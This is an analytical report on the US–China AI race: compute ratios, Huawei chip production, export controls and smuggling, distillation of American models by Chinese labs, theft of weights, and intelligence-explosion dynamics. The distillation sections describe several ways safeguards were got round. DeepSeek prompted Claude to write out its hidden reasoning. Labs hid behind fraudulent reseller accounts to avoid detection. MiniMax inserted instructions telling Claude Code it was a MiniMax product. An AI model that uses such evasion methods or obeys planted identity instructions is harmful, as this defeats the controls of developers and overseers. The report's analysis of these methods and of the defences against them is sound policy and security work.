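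A rough calculation shows how many months a shortage of chips might set a country back. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as the follower, and the leader's stock grows by a factor of g every year. The leader had the follower's present stock log k / log g years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If the leader's stock also triples every year, a follower with a fifth as much compute is almost 18 months behind in chips.

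The lag in models should be shorter, because methods improve as well. Eighteen months ago, the leader had as many chips as the follower has today, but older methods. New methods spread quickly between laboratories through papers, job changes and theft, so the follower can use most of them. If each year better methods also tripled what a chip could achieve (an illustrative figure), g would be 9 and the lag about nine months.

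| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Lag in months if only the stock of chips triples each year | Lag in months if methods also triple its value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 10.6 |
| 11 | 26.2 | 13.1 |

The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by perhaps six to eight months in late 2026. On these assumptions, that lag corresponds to a disadvantage in computing power of between 1.7 and 4.3 to 1. China as a whole has a larger disadvantage in chips, so either compute matters less than the calculation assumes or Chinese companies have found ways to make up for some of the shortage.

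### How much compute each country has

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and other countries 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It also estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies in 2025, and that export controls had made compute about 60% more expensive for them. If American companies paid the price that Chinese companies would have paid without the controls, they were adding about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies.

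The newest estimate, from October 2026, is more favourable to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The estimate uses customs records and includes the chips that China makes itself.

A country's share of computing power depends on whether one counts the chips located there or the chips its companies own. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure leaves out smuggled chips, which a separate Epoch study estimated at about a third of China's compute. Including them would raise the share from 5% to about 7.5%. Neither percentage includes chips that Chinese companies rent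 abroad, so these companies can use more compute than the figures suggest.

The best-supported step in the argument is that the United States has several times as much compute as China. These estimates all rest on incomplete records, and smuggling is hard to measure, but none puts the American advantage below 5 to 1. Epoch also found that the share of compute owned by Chinese companies had been falling.

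### What China could gain by pooling its chips

A country's chips are split among companies and uses, so no one model gets all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, in 2025 Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, some of which it used for things other than AI, while OpenAI had 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. A government that pooled its companies' chips could therefore change how the two countries compare without acquiring more.

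In the project's scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's compute, into one national effort. American chips stay divided among companies, though the largest company's share grows to between 15 and 20% of the world's compute. The United States still has five times as much compute as China (75% versus 15%), but its largest company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese effort. In the table above, those ratios correspond to lags of between two and eight months, and the project forecasts a lag of three to six months.

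The result depends on the United States not doing the same. If it also pooled two-thirds of its chips, its project would have 50% of the world's compute and the ratio would be 5 to 1 again.

Epoch's figures suggest that pooling could have achieved even more at the end of 2025. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, China had about two million, and two-thirds of that is 1.3 million. OpenAI had 1.7 million, only 1.3 times as much, and used about half of it to serve customers. A Chinese national project with 1.3 million and no customers would have had about 1.5 times OpenAI's research compute.

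In theory, then, China could have created a better-equipped research project than OpenAI's. But it would have had to take most of the chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies, and make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together despite their different software. Chinese companies seem to have arranged their own computing power instead. According to the consultant Paul Triolo, cited in Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on data centres abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek work with Huawei.

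The opportunity is also shrinking, because American compute is becoming more concentrated without any government plan. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 it grew faster than the world's total compute. If it quadrupled again in 2026, OpenAI would end the year with 6.8 million H100-equivalents. China would have about 2.9 million if it added only Huawei's output for the year. If China pooled two-thirds of that, OpenAI would still have about 3.5 times as much.

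China's domestic data centres are also small compared with those in the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

### How much Huawei can make

Whether the American advantage lasts depends partly on how many chips China can make for itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The estimate, which Anthropic cites, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027.

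CFR called these assumptions very aggressive, and its figure for 2025 was double the highest public estimate. But Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make 800,000 chips that year. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's share is again just under 4%, and even at the extremes of Epoch's margins of error it would be only 6%.

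American suppliers include Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, as well as Nvidia. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which expects Huawei to make chips with the combined power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2% of the 6.89 million it expects for the United States. Feith, like Anthropic, was arguing for a tougher policy, but Epoch reached a similar result without arguing for one.

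Huawei's main problem in 2026 is memory. The best AI chips get their data from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips next to the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's chips for 2026 use a slower kind, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

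These percentages are for one year's production. China's share of the existing stock is larger because it has bought and smuggled many American chips. If China had two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and added only Huawei's 880,000 in 2026, its stock would grow by 44%. If the world's stock tripled again that year, China's share would fall by about half.

China is also limited by money. Epoch found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. China has an advantage in electricity, but the AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power for its chips through 2028. China's position would improve if transformative AI arrived only in the 2030s, when China could be making many more of its own advanced chips.

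### How Chinese companies get American chips

Because Huawei makes so few chips, China's compute depends heavily on American ones. Washington has tried to limit the supply since 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls a year later, and in December 2024 extended them to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

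Some of the American chips in China arrived legally. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for use in the United States, and an American laboratory had to test the chips first. The chips also carried a 25% tariff if they passed through the United States.

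By July 2026, Washington had licensed more buyers, but hardly any chips had arrived (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). A House committee later counted American approvals for almost 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by CFR. Beijing was also restricting imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

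An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 chips would have added roughly 30% to China's stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping such chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Smuggling has brought in more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Some of the difference may have other causes, but prosecutors have described smuggling operations of similar size. Anthropic mentions that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others were charged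 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in data centres abroad. Until November 2026 this was generally legal, because the controls covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models this way in Southeast Asia.

Moonshot seems to have done so too. According to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), the White House said that the company trained Kimi K3 in Thailand on banned American chips, meaning chips that American companies could not sell to China. If Moonshot only rented them there, it may have broken no rule. People familiar with the company told Reuters in November that it rents the compute for training its models and prefers foreign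 providers. This makes the White House's account more plausible but doesn't confirm the location.

### The rental rule of November 2026

The US government moved to restrict the rental of advanced chips in the autumn, when BIS (2026) announced a rule that would treat remote access to the chips more like shipping them. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know, or have reason to know, that it will provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

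The limit is 12 million points on the American government's scale of processing performance, which is about 750 H100s, or some 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies can't get around the limit by dividing the work between linked data centres, because the rule adds up their compute, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Exporters also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those to qualifying American companies.

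Days before the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides compute to Chinese firms. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and promised to defend Chinese interests.

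Reports of consequences for Chinese laboratories appeared within days. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that it missed that date partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The rental rule took effect too late to have caused the original delay, but the source said that it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a smaller model built on an existing one.

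Moonshot may have more to lose. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025, and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its compute abroad. According to another source, chips available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has looked for compute in Europe and, according to The Information, gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity, which suggests some Chinese customers have already left.

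This evidence is early, and much of it comes from anonymous sources. BIS will decide on licences case by case, and some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. If BIS grants many of the requests, the delays could be short. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Feng also quotes, expects the gap to widen in the near term but thinks the rule could eventually make China less dependent on foreign supplies. Triolo considers 2027 critical because it will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

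### Whether Kimi K3 shows that efficiency can replace chips

A week before Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, announced Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Kimi K3 came within about five months of the frontier. In reactions collected in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that American policy and investment rest on the single assumption that compute determines capability, and that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate. The company had built its own software to use chips efficiently because it did not have enough of them. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team and good research had made up for much of the shortage.

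How much they made up for depends on how many chips Moonshot really had. Patel himself noted that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad. If the White House is right about Thailand, Kimi K3 is partly evidence of a gap in the export controls, and weaker evidence about what can be done with few chips. The same confusion arose over DeepSeek's R1, which early reports said had cost $6 million to train. The AI Futures Project cites a later estimate of $1.6 billion and attributes R1's success to a large purchase of chips just before the controls took effect. The two figures aren't really comparable, since the first covered a single training run and the second the company's stock of servers, but DeepSeek plainly had far more hardware than the $6 million figure suggested.

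In response to the efficiency argument, Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. If Moonshot found a way to get twice as much out of every chip, it could match a rival with twice as many chips, but only until the rival adopted the same method. Moonshot publishes its models' weights, which makes its designs easier to study. To stay level through efficiency alone, it would have to keep finding improvements faster than American companies could copy them, while having fewer chips for experiments.

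China might make up for having less computing power if it had much better researchers. It graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States, though American companies also recruit from the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project doubts that even two to four times as much talent would be enough, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas.

Executives of Chinese AI companies have called compute a main constraint. According to Anthropic, one at a large cloud company said that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. The executives may have wanted to persuade Beijing to allow more imports, but their complaints still count against the view that efficiency has solved the problem.

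Efficient training also helps less with running a finished model. Kimi K3 is too large for one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip Blackwell servers, and McGuire says that almost all the chips capable of running it come from American firms. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, thought that the model produced a lot of text to complete its tasks, so it might not be cheap to run. He suspects that Chinese companies give away their models' weights partly because they lack the chips to serve many customers themselves. Somaia likewise thinks that a small laboratory may be able to make a frontier model even if it can't afford to serve one. With efficient training, China could therefore build a transformative system within months of the United States but still be able to run far fewer copies.

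## Whether copying keeps China close behind

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. If the leader's stock of chips triples every year, and better methods also triple what each chip can achieve every year, a company with a tenth as much compute should be almost 13 months behind. Yet the best Chinese models trailed by only six to eight months in late 2026. A common explanation is that Chinese companies copy much of what American companies discover.

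Copying takes fewer resources than discovering because the follower can skip the experiments that failed. Sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. When Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored about 80% on the same test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less compute.

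Copying narrows a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Epoch AI examined several kinds of copying and found that only distillation clearly helps the follower more.

### Papers, open models and people

Published research helps both countries. DeepSeek, for instance, published two well-known methods. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed, so the model needs less memory to run. Group relative policy optimisation has a model answer the same question many times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so developers don't need to train a second model as a judge. Moonshot described one of Kimi K3's main design features in a technical report in March 2026, four months before it announced the model.

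American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. The American start-up Thinking Machines did the initial training of its model Inkling independently. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, it then used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to use their models' outputs this way. Because Chinese companies publish more of their best work than American ones do, open publication may well help the United States as much as it helps China.

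Unpublished methods leak too. The AI Futures Project notes that a rival can learn a lot by talking to a model, reading the document released with it or hiring the people who built it. It thinks this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Governments could demand more secrecy, but the project expects many researchers would quit if they had to work on an isolated military base without phones.

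Staff who change jobs probably bring more knowledge to American companies than to Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Some leaks are crimes. In 2024, American prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer over stolen AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

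Copying has not freed Chinese companies from doing their own research. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't get complete training recipes from America.

Chinese companies can, however, use American models to help with their research. MiniMax had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write and improve its internal software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI. MiniMax also inserted instructions meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. Chinese companies benefit from a better research tool as soon as they get access to it, but American companies have it earlier.

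### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copying developer sends the stronger model many prompts and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model to predict those answers piece by piece, as with any other text. In the original 2015 method, the weaker model also learned the probability that the stronger one gave to every possible next word. American companies don't show customers those probabilities, so outsiders can train only on the finished text.

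The companies also hide much of their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out.

An experiment by DeepSeek gives an idea of how well distillation works. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce 800,000 examples, or about four billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. Epoch AI lists the results as percentages of problems solved.

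| Model | Weights used at a time, in billions | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The seven-billion-weight model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, the easier mathematics test, but only 69% of its score in science. Judging by MATH alone would overstate how much distillation had copied. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which it distils from its large ones, have a similar weakness and often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

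Distillation also doesn't replace the most expensive part of later training, in which a developer reinforces the model's successful attempts at problems. The model has to generate those attempts itself, which takes most of the compute. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the American open model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. A company that has distilled a good starting point still needs its own practice problems, software and chips to improve the model further.

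### The evidence that Chinese companies distil American models

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access. In June, it told two senators that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 more between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

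| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents, programming |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agents, programming, long tasks |

Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Resellers supplied the access, and one ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Alibaba's total averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy programmer might make as many, so no single account would have stood out.

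Lambert guesses that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. At the same rate, Alibaba would have collected roughly 290 to 720 billion. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens for the equivalent stage of training. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much, though the company may have had other sources. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

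In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic had, accusing the same four companies, plus Z.ai and StepFun, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, and called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 alone.

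The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, so GPT-5 can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also base their conclusion that distillation is the core of Chinese development on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, neither of which measures how much distillation improved the models.

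### The dispute over Kimi K3

In the best-known accusation, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

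This is good evidence that Kimi K3's training data included text written by some version of Claude, but much weaker evidence that it included text written by Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and kept it switched off for part of that time. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to have had any effect. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers complained that the White House had given no evidence.

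The day before Kratsios spoke, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, responded to the rumours. He told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's improvement came from original design work and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says that its new design made training about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. But a model can have an original design and still learn partly from Claude's answers, and Huang's denial doesn't rule that out. Alibaba had no comment on the accusation against it (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). The Chinese government has called such claims groundless and attributes the country's progress to its own research and investment and to international cooperation.

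The accusers have interests too. Anthropic competes with these companies and cites distillation as a reason for tighter export controls. It is also contesting lawsuits from music publishers, who say it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude.

### How many months distillation is worth

Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute "several times" without closing it, but admits the evidence is thin. Olmo 3 beat comparable open models with a sixth as much training data, but its developers also used other techniques, so distillation alone probably reduced the data needed by less than a factor of six.

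If distillation triples the value of the follower's compute, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold, and on the growth rates assumed above the lag falls from almost 13 months to between six and seven. The lag would be about nine months if distillation only doubled the value, and about five if it quadrupled it. These results are close to the actual lag of Chinese models in 2026, but they don't show that distillation explains it, because the growth rates are illustrative and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and make their own discoveries.

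Anthropic similarly argued in May 2026 that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the gaps in its chip controls. This estimate combines the effects of both policies, so the effect of stopping distillation alone can't be determined from it.

Several researchers think distillation has a smaller effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that text from frontier models is an excellent way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that distillation is the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects doesn't consider it crucial either. Even Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist who attacked Moonshot for giving its model away, conceded that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance.

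Lambert adds that distillation has become less important as developers have put more compute into reinforcing a model's own successful attempts. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and open-weight models are now good enough to teach other models. He expects distillation to help most when a model moves into a field where its developer has little experience. His example is a research physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

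This evidence suggests that copying adds a few months of progress in general ability, which is less than the agencies' phrase "critical core" implies. Kratsios himself had written in April that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Why a copier stays behind

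Even with perfect distillation, a copy lags the American original by the sum of three periods: how long the American company holds back the finished model, how long the follower needs to collect outputs, and how long it needs to train on them. If these are two months, one month and three months, the copy is ready six months after the original, and by then the American company has probably finished a better model.

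A follower can shorten the part of the delay it controls. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Distilled text can also be used in the later stages of training, so the follower doesn't always have to start a new model from scratch. But because a follower can't collect answers from a model before it exists, distillation can explain a lag of several months but can't by itself produce a Chinese lead.

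Despite this limit, a model can overtake the one it copies if it also learns from other sources. One version of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, outperformed the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus models into it so well. A Chinese company that caught up by copying would need only a modest discovery of its own to take the lead. Epoch thinks such discoveries are more likely to come from the companies with the most compute. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed the design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models.

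### What happens when American companies withhold their best models

Each month that an American company keeps a model to itself is another month before anyone can distil it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and by the summer the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models to the public, as Froman remarked when he interviewed Chris McGuire. Withholding a model slows distillation more than it slows other copying, because researchers still move between organizations, and some of their methods still spread, as does news that a capability exists.

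Hacking offers a partial test of how much Kimi K3 owes to distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so distillers can collect few good answers about hacking, and it was one of Kimi K3's weakest areas. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain both the model's strength in programming and its weakness in hacking. That is plausible, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking. Kimi K3 also trailed by more than half a year on very hard mathematics problems, which American companies have no comparable reason to block.

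Companies can also make released models harder to copy. The September advisory recommends checking customers' identities and watching for accounts that run around the clock. If a company suspects distillation, the agencies advise it to shorten the reasoning it shows, vary its answers or quietly switch the customer to a weaker model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about suspicious accounts.

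Such defences may already be working, since they reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which was due in November. This is only one case. Tighter chip rules also took effect that month, so it will be hard to separate the two effects in later models.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would set Chinese labs back only temporarily. Independent companies such as Moonshot would suffer most, while ByteDance and Xiaomi have large stores of their own data. American companies would also lose money if they withheld their models for long. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access through the interfaces that distillers use, because so much of its business depends on those sales.

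### Stolen weights

Withholding a model makes its weights more valuable to steal. A thief could run the model as soon as it had enough chips, without having to train a copy. It could also distil the model far more effectively than a customer, because it would have the model's full output probabilities and hidden reasoning, and nobody could cut off its access. Theft is the only form of copying that could bring transformative AI to both countries almost at once.

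Some press coverage confuses stealing a model with distillation, which involves collecting a large number of a model's answers without obtaining the model itself. The Washington Examiner described the campaigns in Kratsios's April memo as foreigners cracking into American networks to extract models. But according to Axios, Kratsios accused them in the memo of using proxy accounts and tricking the models into revealing information.

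It is uncertain how well companies could stop a determined state from stealing their models' weights. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack a model's weights and concluded that protecting them from the most capable states would require much more investment over the coming years. The report is more than two years old, so it is a weak guide to defences in late 2026.

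In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both secret methods and finished weights but never fully closes the gap. A theft brings the two countries level only at the moment it happens. If China then advanced at half the leader's speed because it had fewer chips, it would be three months behind again after six months, and six months behind after a year. For transformative AI to arrive in both countries at nearly the same time, China would have to steal the transformative model itself soon after its developer finished it, or keep stealing each new model until then.

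## Whether automated AI research would widen a small lead

If one country stole the other's model weights, the country that advances faster would soon pull ahead again. Each country's pace increasingly depends on AI itself, because laboratories use their models to design and test better ones. A better model can do more of the work of building its successor, so the successor arrives sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. He reasoned that a machine far cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

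Many forecasters think this loop will determine how much a lead matters. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it would widen the gap in ability between the leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Anthropic argues that the loop favours whoever has more chips, because chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and better models then help find further methods.

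### What happens to a six-month lag

Suppose the leader's AI takes over most of its research. In the next 12 months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in ten years at its old pace, then returns to that pace because the easy improvements have run out. A follower starts the same period of fast progress six months later. If it also takes 12 months, it stays six months behind. If it takes 24 months because it has fewer chips, it finishes 18 months behind.

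These invented numbers show how the lag in months can differ from the gap in capability, which the table gives in years of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the leader's fast stretch began | Gap to an equally fast follower | Gap to a follower half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A follower that advances equally fast stays six months behind, but for half a year that lag equals five years of progress at the ordinary pace. The gap in capability is largest while the leader is moving fastest, and it narrows again once the follower has gone through the same acceleration.

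The final lag is the starting lag plus however much longer the follower takes than the leader. A follower that copied enough to finish in nine months would end up only three months behind. One that would have needed 24 months alone but saved 12 by copying would still be six months behind.

A faster explosion would add less to the lag. If the leader took two months to complete it and the follower took four, the lag would grow only from six months to eight. But the leader would finish four months before the follower started, and during those four months it would be more than ten years of ordinary progress ahead.

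### Why a thousandfold workforce might be only 25 times as fast

A laboratory with automated researchers can add more by running more copies, but it still needs chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which near-superintelligent systems multiply the research workforce by 1,000, each copy is as productive as the best human AI researchers, and the stock of chips stays the same. In that case, progress becomes only 25 times as fast.

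Even then, a year of ordinary progress would take the United States about two weeks, and a six-month lead would amount to more than 12 years of ordinary progress if the pace lasted that long. But adding more AI researchers would help less and less unless the laboratory also got more chips.

This estimate is one reason the project doubts that human talent could make up for China's shortage of chips. That seems too dismissive for now, because if speed rises with the workforce to the power of 0.47 at every scale (1,000^0.47 is about 25), a fourfold advantage in researchers would make progress 1.9 times as fast.

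Automation would remove most of that advantage, because the number of human researchers matters little once AI systems do nearly all the research. Those systems need chips, so a country with half the compute could run only half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. If progress depends only on those two things, and doubling both doubles the speed of progress, that country would advance half as fast, like the slower follower in the table.

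The AI Futures Project expects China to be at a disadvantage of up to two to one even if it pools most of its chips. In the project's scenario, China is still only three to six months behind, partly because it has stolen methods and weights.

### Whether better software can keep improving itself

Because chips take much longer to make than copies of a program, theorists have asked whether better software alone could keep the loop going. Tom Davidson, who has written on the subject for the research group Forethought, and his colleagues adapted an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation, it is:

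rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

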